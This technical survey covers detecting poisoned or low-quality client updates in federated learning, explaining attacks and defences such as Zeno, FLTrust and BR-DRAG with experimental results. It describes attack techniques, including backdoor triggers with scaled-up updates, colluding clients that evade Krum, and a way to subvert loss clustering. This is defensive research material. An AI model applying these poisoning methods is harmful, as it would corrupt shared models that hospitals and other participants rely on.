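# Detecting Malicious or Low-Quality Clients in Federated Learning Without a Server-Held Validation Dataset

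## How federated learning works and what a server can see of its clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They argued for it mainly on privacy grounds, because a phone holds photos and typed messages, including passwords, that its owner may not want in a data centre. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that Google has since used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, and more than ten drug companies for drug discovery.

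Because the server never sees the clients' private data, it cannot check that data for problems. It has to work out from what a client sends whether the client's data is bad or the client is lying.

### One training round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which can be written as a vector $w$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of examples. In federated learning this happens in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, divides a round into five steps:

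1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent: take a small batch of examples, find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, move the parameters a short way in that direction, and repeat.
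4. The server collects the results and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined change to the shared model.

What client $k$ contributes is its client update, $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$, the difference between the parameters after its local training and the parameters it downloaded in round $t$. (Some systems send $w_k$ itself. The server knows $w_t$, so this comes to the same thing.) Federated averaging, or FedAvg, the rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, takes a weighted mean:

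$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over those clients. A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.6. The server has to trust the value of $n_k$ that each client reports.

Federated learning systems differ enormously in scale. For phone applications, the survey gives a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably help train a given model at most once. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes federations of institutions as much smaller, typically with 2 to 100 reliable clients. Scale matters for detection because a server can build up a record only of clients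 that take part more than once.

In the basic design, the server sees every client update in full. For one of the small networks that McMahan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, that is 1,663,370 numbers per client per round. These numbers can reveal a lot about the client's data. In a simple text model that only registers which words occur, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Many designs therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inspecting individual updates as something a server can do only when secure aggregation is absent. To judge clients by their individual updates, a server has to give up that protection or find some way around it.

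### Why one bad update is enough

One client can shift a plain average by any amount. Suppose ten clients with equal weight each send a value for a single parameter. If nine honest clients send +1, the tenth can make the average −10 by sending −109, because (9 − 109)/10 = −10.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. "Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may send anything at all. Let the server compute any fixed linear combination $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the $n$ vectors it receives, with no weight $\lambda_i$ equal to zero, and let $U$ be whatever result the attacker would like. The attacker, as client $n$, sends

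$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

Substituting this into the sum cancels the honest clients' terms and leaves $U$. To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker must know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need this precision, because a large enough vector in almost any direction will do. Blanchard and colleagues add that the server could cancel the attack by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but that it would first have to know which client to exclude.

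### Malicious, low-quality and unusual clients

Suppose that a dozen hospitals are training a model to read chest X-rays. Three quite different things can make one hospital's update stand out.

A malicious client deliberately sends harmful updates, for example because an intruder has taken over the hospital's machine. Its attack is untargeted if it aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a company might do this to sabotage a competitor's system. A targeted attack aims to change the model's behavior only on particular inputs or tasks. A backdoor attack is a targeted attack that leaves the model working normally except on inputs that carry a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a small mark in the corner of an X-ray could make the model report a healthy lung.

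The attacker can tamper with the training data or with the update itself, and tampering with the update is usually much more effective. Cao and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on FedAvg, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the model misclassified 4% of test images without an attack. Label flipping, in which the malicious clients relabel each digit $l$ as $9 - l$ and then train as usual, raised the error rate only to 6%. An attack that computes harmful updates directly raised it to 28%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the same attack raised the error rate from 16% to 81%.

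To plant the backdoor, each malicious client copied some of its images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, labeled them 0, and added them to its training data. After training, it multiplied its update by 100, the number of clients, to offset the dilution from averaging. The resulting model classified every stamped image as a 0 but misread only 2% of ordinary digits, fewer than with no attack, so testing it on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor.

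A hospital can also do harm without meaning to, for example if its records system has attached the wrong diagnoses to a tenth of its images. A client like this, which is honest but has noisy, mislabelled or otherwise poor data, is called a low-quality client. An update depends on the data and the training procedure, not on intent, so a careless hospital and a label-flipping attacker that have the same wrong labels and train in the same way send the same vector. This may not matter much for protecting the model, since the server should reject both updates, and *GShield* (2025) presents a defence meant to catch malicious and low-quality updates together. The difference matters a lot afterwards, because the attacker should be excluded, while the careless hospital needs help with its records.

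The children's hospital has good images and correct labels, but its patients have smaller chests and different diseases, so its update points in a different direction from most others. It is an unusual honest client, one with good data that differ from most other clients' data. Discarding its update would be a loss, because it may be the only hospital whose data can teach the model about children. Under the theory of Byzantine failures, such a client can still count as a failure. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how the data are distributed across machines as one practical cause of such failures, along with stalled processes.

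Unusual honest clients also make attackers harder to detect, because a harmful update stands out less when honest updates already point in many directions. In most of the experiments by Fang and colleagues, error rates rose as the clients' data became less alike, both with and without an attack.

### How researchers simulate clients that differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are independent draws from one common distribution. Otherwise they are non-IID, which in federated learning usually means that client $i$ draws from a distribution $P_i$ that differs from the $P_j$ of client $j$. McMahan and colleagues note that in the non-IID setting, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the loss over all clients' data. An honest client then optimizes a somewhat different objective from the server's.

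Clients can differ in many ways, but most experiments vary only each client's mix of classes. Researchers divide an ordinary public dataset unevenly among the clients, generally by one of two methods.

The group split comes from Fang and colleagues. For data with $M$ classes, the experimenter randomly divides the clients into $M$ groups. An example of class $c$ goes to group $c$ with probability $q$ and to each other group with probability $(1-q)/(M-1)$. Each client in the receiving group is equally likely to get the example. The data are IID when $q = 1/M$, and each client holds a single class when $q = 1$.

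With MNIST's ten classes, 100 clients and $q = 0.5$, an image of a 5 goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each of the other nine groups with probability 0.5/9, or about 0.056. MNIST has 60,000 training images, roughly 6,000 per digit, so group 5 receives about 3,000 fives and about 333 of each other digit. Each of the group's ten clients gets about 300 fives and 33 of each other digit. When the classes are balanced, $q$ is the share of a client's data that comes from its main class. This way of splitting the data is a fairly easy test for methods that look for outliers, because every client has nine others with nearly the same mix and no honest client is as isolated as the children's hospital.

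The other recipe uses the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. In the version by Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, each client $k$ draws its own list of class shares,

$$\pi_k \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population and $\alpha$ controls how closely clients follow it. As $\alpha$ grows, all clients approach the same mix. As it shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with one class chosen at random. Another common version works class by class, drawing the shares of each class that go to the various clients, so that clients also end up with different amounts of data. The same $\alpha$ therefore does not mean the same thing in every paper. Nguyen and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10,000 in the literature.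 They class values around 0.1 as strongly non-IID, 0.5 as moderate, and 100 or more as nearly IID.

Such differences between clients' data can lower the shared model's accuracy even when every client is honest, so poor accuracy is weak evidence that anyone is cheating. With 100 honest clients and CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues report accuracy as low as 30.1% for plain federated averaging in the most skewed settings, where a modified server step raised it to 76.9%. Training on the pooled data gave 86.0%.

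Both recipes also simplify how real clients' data differ. Some datasets have natural boundaries, such as handwriting sorted by writer or medical images sorted by hospital, and their clients differ in class mix, appearance and quantity all at once. Nguyen and colleagues warn that results from a fixed $\alpha$ can overestimate accuracy and stability in real deployments. Detection results on simulated splits probably overestimate real performance too.

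### Scores, thresholds and errors

A client score is any number the server computes for a client from what it can see. The server flags clients whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), for instance, the server learns how much weight to give each client in the average, and a client counts as malicious if its final weight is below 0.0001. If 200 clients had equal weights, each would have a weight of 0.005, fifty times the threshold.

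Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, measure such verdicts in three ways. Detection accuracy is the share of all clients that the server classifies correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags as malicious, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious clients that it lets through. If a fraction $m$ of the clients is malicious, then

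$$\text{accuracy} = (1-m)(1-\text{FPR}) + m(1-\text{FNR})$$

A low-quality client that the server flags counts as a false positive here, even if the model is better off without it.

Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. If 30% of clients are malicious, a detector that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 0.70. This seems to have happened in one of the tests by Dou and colleagues, which ran an existing detector, FLDetector, against a mixture of two attacks. They report an accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate of 0.00, but by their own definitions those two rates would give an accuracy of 0.30. Swapping the two rates gives the reported accuracy and also reconciles most of their other results, so the columns were almost certainly swapped, which would mean that FLDetector flagged no clients.

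The learned-weights method also had a weak spot on MNIST, with $q = 0.6$ and 10% of clients malicious, where it caught 70% of the malicious clients with an accuracy of 0.94. For every 100 clients, this means 6 errors, in which it missed 3 of the 10 malicious clients and flagged 3 of the 90 honest ones. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* treats such false positives as less critical when most clients are honest. This is reasonable if the 3 flagged honest clients are much like the other 87. If they are the only clients with a certain kind of data, the model loses all data of that kind, and the false positive rate does not show this.

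Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an experiment, the researcher knows which clients are malicious and can measure this tradeoff, but a working server does not have that information.

If a server had access to a client's data, it could judge the client's update fairly easily by inspecting the labels, rerunning the training and comparing the results. Without that access, it could instead judge updates using a validation set, a small trusted dataset held on the server. But to represent all the clients, this set would have to reflect data the server has never seen, and Dou and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, for a server to know exactly how those data are distributed. A validation set of adults' X-rays, for example, could easily make an update from a children's hospital look worse than it is.

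## Scoring updates with a dataset held by the server

A server that holds even a few examples with trusted labels can test a client update before accepting it. The three main ways of doing this date from 2019 and 2020, and designs from 2025 and 2026 still build on them. The server can measure how a client changes the error of the combined model. It can apply each update separately and check whether the loss falls. Or it can train on its own examples and compare the clients' updates with the result. All three require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

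### Rejecting clients by their effect on error or loss

Reject on Negative Impact is an older defence against poisoned training data. It measures how much each training example raises the error rate of the finished model and discards the worst examples. Fang and colleagues adapted it to federated learning by testing whole clients instead of single examples. In each round, the server takes the following steps for every client:

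1. Combine all the clients' models into a shared model $A$.
2. Combine all of them except this client's into a second model $B$.
3. Measure the error rates $E_A$ and $E_B$ of the two models on the validation set.
4. Record the difference $E_A - E_B$ as the client's score. A large positive value means that the client makes the shared model worse.

The server then removes the $c$ clients with the highest scores and combines the updates from the rest. It has to know $c$, an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, in advance. Fang and colleagues also tried a version that uses the loss instead of the error rate, and one that removes every client that fails either test.

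They tested all three on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. For the validation set they took 100 images at random from MNIST's test data, so it represented the task fairly. The server combined the models by one of three rules: Krum, which keeps only the model closest to its neighbours; the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging; or the median of each parameter. The attacker tailored the malicious models either to Krum or to the trimmed mean. With no attack and no rejection step, the shared model's error rate was 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median. Under attack, the error rates were as follows:

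| Combining rule | Attack tailored to | No rejection | Rejection by error | Rejection by loss | Rejection by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

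Rejection by loss completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, bringing the error back to 0.12. It did little against the attack on Krum, leaving an error rate of 0.58, which still makes the model useless. In several cases the defence increased the error. For example, all three versions did so when the median faced the attack tailored to Krum. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of honest clients.

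The small dataset and the small influence of each client probably explain much of the table. The error rate on 100 images can change only in steps of 0.01, and a single client out of 100 will often not change it, so the server has to choose among many tied scores. The loss responds to much smaller changes, which is consistent with its better results.

The method is also weak against clients that collude, because the server leaves out only one client at a time. To defeat Krum, the attacker makes its 20 models nearly identical, so that each has many close neighbours. If Krum picks one of these models and the server leaves out the client that sent it, Krum can pick another that is almost the same. Models $A$ and $B$ are then about equally bad, and the malicious client gets a score near zero.

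The server also removes $c$ clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. Fang and colleagues note that this makes the shared model slower to adapt to new data, because a client with new data can look malicious.

### Zeno

*Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) scores each update separately against the current model, which avoids the problem with colluding clients. Twenty copies of a harmful update all get the same low score.

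In their setting each client sends a gradient $u$, which points in the direction in which the loss on its data rises fastest. The server moves the parameters $x$ a short way in the opposite direction, to $x - \gamma u$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The score is

$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on a small batch of the server's examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server applied this update and no other. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalizes long updates, because a long step in a wrong direction does more damage than a short one.

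Take three invented clients, with a current loss of 2.00, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0005$:

| Client | Loss after its step | Fall in loss | Length of $u$ | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.90 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.092 |
| Honest, with a very long update | 1.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Malicious, with the sign of its update reversed | 2.11 | −0.11 | 4 | 0.008 | −0.118 |

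The server ranks the $m$ clients by score, drops the $b$ lowest and averages the rest. Here, setting $b = 1$ drops the malicious client, while $b = 2$ also drops an honest one. The server doesn't need to know the exact number $q$ of malicious clients, but $b$ has to be at least $q$. The server draws a new batch of examples in each round, after the updates have arrived, so that an attacker can't tailor an update to them.

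The ranking limits the harm a malicious client can do even if the server keeps its update. Suppose the server keeps the best 12 of 20 updates and at least 12 clients are honest. Honest updates could then fill all 12 places, so each malicious update that the server keeps displaces an honest one that scored no higher. Measured on the server's examples, the malicious update therefore does no more harm than the honest one would have done.

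Xie and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the expected change in the true loss $F$ in one round:

$$\text{expected change} \;\le\; \gamma\Big(KV + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma G\,(L+\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla F(x)\|^2\Big), \qquad K = \frac{(m-q)(b-q+1)}{(m-b)^2}$$

Here $V$ bounds the variance of the honest gradients, $G$ bounds their average squared length, $L$ describes how sharply the loss can curve, and $\beta$ is a constant tied to $\rho$. The last term in the brackets represents progress, and the other two represent how much noise and a finite step size reduce it. The factor $K$ reflects the harm from dropping more clients than necessary. With 20 clients, 8 of them malicious, $K$ is 0.08 if the server drops exactly 8 clients and 0.94 if it drops 12 to be safe.

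This bound does not include the number of examples in the server's batch, so in theory one example per round is enough. The bound does require $f_r$ to be an unbiased estimate of $F$, meaning that it equals $F$ on average. The server could meet this condition by drawing one X-ray at random in each round from the pooled records of all the hospitals. If some clients treat children, a batch drawn only from adult hospitals would not meet it, even with ten thousand X-rays.

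Xie and colleagues extend the guarantee to clients whose data differ, but still require $f_r$ to be unbiased. They justify this condition with the example of volunteer computing, in which a coordinator holds the entire training set and sends different parts to volunteers' machines. In federated learning, the server has no such access. The extended bound also contains an error term proportional to $b/m$, which doesn't shrink with more training. This makes sense because dropping clients whose data differ from the others' also discards information found only in their data.

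In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the server scored updates on four examples per round. The faulty clients either flipped their labels or reversed the sign of their updates. When 12 of the 20 were faulty, Zeno was the only method tested that converged in every experiment. Its advantage was smaller with 8 faulty clients. Krum did about as well against flipped labels, and even plain averaging worked against reversed signs, because the reversed updates were of ordinary length and the 12 honest ones outweighed them. When the clients trained on separate parts of the data, Zeno still made reasonable progress while Krum did much worse, though the server still had the whole dataset to score with.

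### FLTrust

In FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, the server collects a small clean root dataset, about 100 examples by default. In each round, the server trains on this dataset exactly as a client would and obtains its own update, $g_0$. It then processes each client update $g_i$ in three steps.

1. It computes the cosine similarity between $g_i$ and $g_0$:

$$c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

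The cosine similarity $c_i$ between the client's update and the server's is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The client's trust score is $\max(0, c_i)$, so an update that points 90 degrees or more away from the server's gets no weight.

2. It rescales $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.

3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

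$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} \sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

If three clients have cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, their weights in the average are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Multiplying an update by 100, as in the backdoor attack described earlier, doesn't help the attacker, because the server undoes the scaling in the second step. The same step lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues justify by arguing that short updates are more likely to be honest. An attacker can still choose the direction of its update, but the update gets less weight the further it turns from the server's direction.

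Cao and colleagues removed parts of the rule in tests on MNIST, with $q = 0.5$ and 20% of clients malicious, and found that each part mattered. The full method had an error rate of 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 with one. When they let negative similarities count, the error rose to 0.28 even without an attack, and to at least 0.90 under every attack. When they left out the rescaling, the scaled-up backdoor attack raised the error to 0.94. When they added the server's own update to the average with a trust score of 1, an attack tailored to the method also raised the error to 0.94. They suggest that this addition gives the small root dataset too much influence at the honest clients' expense. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 0.21, so the clients' updates make the shared model much more accurate.

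On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and $q = 0.5$, the error rates were:

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Label flipping | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Tailored to Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Tailored to trimmed mean and median | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Backdoor with scaled-up updates | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
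| Tailored to FLTrust | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

With ten classes, an error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing. The backdoor worked on 96% of stamped images under the median, 7% under Krum and 2% under FLTrust. Krum did badly even without an attack, although the server supplied the exact number of malicious clients. It uses a single client's update in each round, and here no client has typical data.

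These results depend on how Cao and colleagues built the root dataset. They drew its 100 examples uniformly at random from the clients' pooled clean data, then removed those examples from the clients. A real server can't do this because it never sees those data. In practice, they suggest making the examples by hand. Google enlisted its employees to type for next-word prediction on its keyboard, and a company that wants to recognize digits could hire people to label some. But employees may not type like other users, and the defence failed when Cao and colleagues deliberately skewed the root dataset far enough.

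The theorem behind FLTrust has the same limitation. It assumes that every client's data and the root dataset are independent samples from one distribution. It also assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, roughly a single smooth bowl, which is not true of neural networks. Under these and some technical conditions, with one training step per round, the parameters $w^t$ after $t$ rounds satisfy with high probability

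$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\kappa)^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{\kappa}$$

where $w^*$ is the best possible model, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ describes how fast training converges. (Cao and colleagues write $\rho$ for $\kappa$.) The first term dies away as training goes on. The second remains, and $\Delta_1$ is proportional to $\sqrt{1/|D_0|}$, where $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. Four times as many root examples halve $\Delta_1$.

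This holds for any number of malicious clients because every update that gets any weight has the same length as the server's own update, $g_0$, and lies within 90 degrees of it. The average therefore can't be longer than $g_0$ or point away from it. But because the bound holds whatever the clients send, it doesn't improve when more of them are honest. It depends entirely on the root dataset, and so on the assumption that this dataset comes from the right distribution.

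### Doing without an honest majority

The main advantage of server-held data is that honest clients don't have to outnumber malicious ones. A server that can only compare clients with one another has to treat what most of them send as normal. If 60 of 100 clients collude, their updates form the majority, and the honest ones look like outliers. Krum's guarantee therefore requires fewer than half of the clients to be malicious. The trimmed mean has the same limit, because trimming one value from each end for every malicious client would otherwise leave none. A trusted dataset gives the server a standard that no client controls, which is why Zeno's guarantee needs only one honest client.

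This matters because an attacker may be able to create clients easily. A company that lets any phone join has little to stop someone from registering thousands of fake ones.

In tests by Cao and colleagues on MNIST with $q = 0.5$, FLTrust withstood existing attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate to 0.90 with just 10% malicious. They also designed an attack against FLTrust in which the attacker knows every client's update and the server's, and searches step by step for the directions that move the average furthest from where it would be without the attack. They report that FLTrust withstands this attack only up to somewhat over 40% malicious clients on the same MNIST split and up to 60% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

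*FedGreed* (2025), which presents another loss-based method, gives the usual reason why a server with a trusted dataset still needs clients: their data can approximate the true loss much better than the server's can, partly because there is more of it. This method too requires only one uncompromised client per round, which may be a different one each time.

### Clustering clients by loss

Both rejection by loss and Zeno need a limit on the number of malicious clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the losses to decide how many clients to drop. The server computes the loss of each client's model on its trusted examples and splits the losses into two groups by 2-means clustering. This method places one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, and assigns every other loss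 to the nearer centre. The server then averages only the models in the low-loss group.

Kritharakis and colleagues explain why this should work for the simplest case, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let $f$ be the true loss and $f_S$ the loss on the server's examples, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\delta$. The lowest value of $f_S$ among all clients can't exceed the average value of $f_S$ among the honest ones. Switching from $f$ to $f_S$ and back costs at most $\delta$ each way, so

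$$f(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f\big(x^{(i)}_{t+1}\big) + 2\delta$$

where $x^{(i)}_{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model and $N_t$ is the number of honest clients in the round. The malicious clients have dropped out of the formula altogether. If the server's examples come from the right distribution, $\delta$ shrinks as their number grows. If they come from a different one, part of $\delta$ remains however many there are.

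In their tests, 5 of 10 clients were malicious from round 15 of 50. When these clients flipped their labels, clustering had an average accuracy of 98.4% on MNIST, compared with 48.7% for Krum and 36.7% for plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, clustering had 64.9%, Krum 60.2% and plain averaging 31.8%. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, did as well as clustering on CIFAR-10 but fell to 49.8% on MNIST.

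The test conditions were favourable. All clients had IID data, and Kritharakis and colleagues leave non-IID data to future work. From their description, the server also had about as many images for scoring models as each client had for training, roughly 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for MNIST.

An attacker could also exploit the two-means clustering. Suppose the honest models have losses of about 0.3, four malicious ones have losses of 0.9, and a fifth malicious client sends a model with a loss of 50. The clusters then form around 0.3 and 50, which puts the four models at 0.9 in the good group. In the tests, all the malicious clients in a run used the same kind of attack, so this probably never happened. The method also splits the clients into two groups when all of them are honest. This does little harm when their data are alike. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.0%, against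 67.3% for plain averaging. When their data differ, the high-loss group would tend to consist of the clients whose data least resemble the server's.

### Correcting updates instead of dropping them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that FLTrust ignores any update more than 90 degrees from the server's, even though an honest client with unusual data can easily send one. Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every update and pulls each one towards the server's.

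As in FLTrust, the server trains on a root dataset to get a reference update $r$. For each client update $g$, it computes the cosine similarity $s$ between $g$ and $r$, and from that a degree of divergence $\lambda = c\,(1 - s)$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The corrected update is

$$v = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g + \lambda\, r$$

The server averages these corrected updates with equal weights. In the experiments with attacks, Xiao and colleagues set $c = 0.5$. With this value, an update that points the same way as $r$ keeps its direction, and one at right angles to $r$ becomes an even mixture of itself and $r$. If an attacker sends an update exactly opposite to $r$, then $\lambda = 1$ and the server replaces it with its own update.

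With $c = 0.5$, the part of $v$ along the server's direction has length $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+s^2)\|r\|$, which is at least half the length of $r$. The perpendicular part is at most about 0.65 times the length of $r$. Every client's corrected update, honest or malicious, therefore moves the model at least half a step in the server's direction. This is strong protection if the root dataset is good, but it also means that every round pushes the model towards whatever the root dataset favours, even if all the clients' data point elsewhere.

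Xiao and colleagues prove convergence without limiting the share of malicious clients or assuming that clients' data are alike. They do assume that the honest updates, suitably weighted, agree at least slightly, on average, with the reference direction. This assumption held when they checked it on CIFAR-100.

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG on data divided among 40 clients by Dirichlet splits with parameters of 0.1 and 0.5. The server picked 10 of the 40 clients each round. When 30% of clients were malicious and reversed the signs of their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust on CIFAR-10 by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points respectively. It also kept converging with 60% of clients malicious. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the formula given for FLTrust differs from the one Cao and colleagues published. The formula in Xiao and colleagues' paper gives each client's update the server's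 direction but keeps the update's original length, so clients contribute no directions and an attacker can still inflate its update. If Xiao and colleagues ran that version, the comparison is unfair to FLTrust.

BR-DRAG did worse when FLTrust's trust scores replaced its correction. In this variant, the server divides the weighted sum of updates by the number of clients, rather than by the sum of the trust scores as FLTrust does. Its steps are therefore much shorter than FLTrust's when most similarities are low, which could explain part of the gap.

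Xiao and colleagues used a default root dataset of 3,000 examples, thirty times as many as FLTrust's default, though they describe the size as in line with earlier work, including FLTrust.

### Letting the server take part in training

FLTrust keeps the server's own update out of the average. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, take the opposite approach: the server uses its examples to filter the clients' updates and then trains the shared model on them as well. Each round has four stages after the clients have sent their updates:

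1. The server filters the updates. One version drops every update more than 90 degrees from the direction that would lower the server's own loss. The other computes a simplified Zeno score, which estimates the fall in loss from the gradient instead of measuring it, and drops the worst half.
2. It combines the remaining updates by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This resists outliers as long as fewer than half of the updates are malicious.
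3. It shortens the result if it exceeds a fixed length.
4. It trains the resulting model on its own examples for a few steps, with a weight $\gamma$ that controls how much they count. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the learning rate in Zeno.)

The first two stages complement each other because the filter can restore the honest majority that the geometric median needs. In the experiments, the server sampled 20 clients per round. If 60% of all clients are malicious, a typical round has 8 honest clients and 12 malicious ones, which is too many malicious clients for the geometric median. A perfect filter that drops 10 updates would leave 8 from honest clients and 2 from malicious ones.

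Mai and colleagues deliberately gave the server poor data. For EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, it had 900 synthetic images that they made with a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10 it had 900 photographs from a different collection, which contained no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Training on these examples alone gave an accuracy of about 22% at best. Half of the malicious clients reversed and rescaled their updates, and the other half shifted their labels by one class. The accuracies on EMNIST, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and the geometric median throughout, were:

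| Use of the server's data | No malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 81.5% | 4.8% |
| Loss-based filter only | 84.1% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| Server training only ($\gamma = 0.1$) | 84.9% | 81.7% | 7.8% |
| Both | 83.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |

With 45 classes, random guessing would give 2.2% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 44.6% with 60% of clients malicious, and every other row of the table was below 13%.

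With 30% of clients malicious, the filter on its own cut accuracy from 81.5% to 67.1%. It drops half of the 20 updates when only about 6 are malicious, so it loses at least 4 honest ones. The geometric median could already handle the malicious ones. When Mai and colleagues kept the filter but replaced the geometric median with a plain average, accuracy was only 11 to 12% on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and 30% of clients malicious.

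The version that filters by angle could fail even when all clients were honest. In that setting, on EMNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and $\gamma = 1$, it reached 61.1%, compared with 85.5% when the server trained on its data but didn't filter. Mai and colleagues explain that the model had settled at a low point of the server's own loss. From there, the clients' updates looked like steps in the wrong direction, so the server rejected them and the model stopped learning.

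## Why differing client data make the server's dataset unrepresentative

Mai and colleagues gave their server poor data on purpose, but a server with good data can also reject honest updates if the clients' data differ. *FoggyTrust* (2026), like Xiao and colleagues, makes this criticism of FLTrust. A short calculation shows why this happens and how large the effect can be.

### Scores measure shared classes as well as honesty

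The main part of Zeno's score is the fall in loss on the server's examples. Let $f_V$ be that loss over the whole validation set and $u_i$ the gradient from client $i$, with the parameters $x$ and the learning rate $\gamma$ as before. Over a short step the loss changes almost linearly, so

$$f_V(x) - f_V(x - \gamma u_i) \;\approx\; \gamma\,\langle \nabla f_V(x),\, u_i\rangle$$

Zeno++, a later version by Xie and colleagues, uses the right-hand side directly, so the server doesn't have to measure the loss for every client. It also rescales each $u_i$ to the length of the server's gradient, so only the angle to that gradient can distinguish one update from another. Zeno++ and FLTrust therefore measure nearly the same thing.

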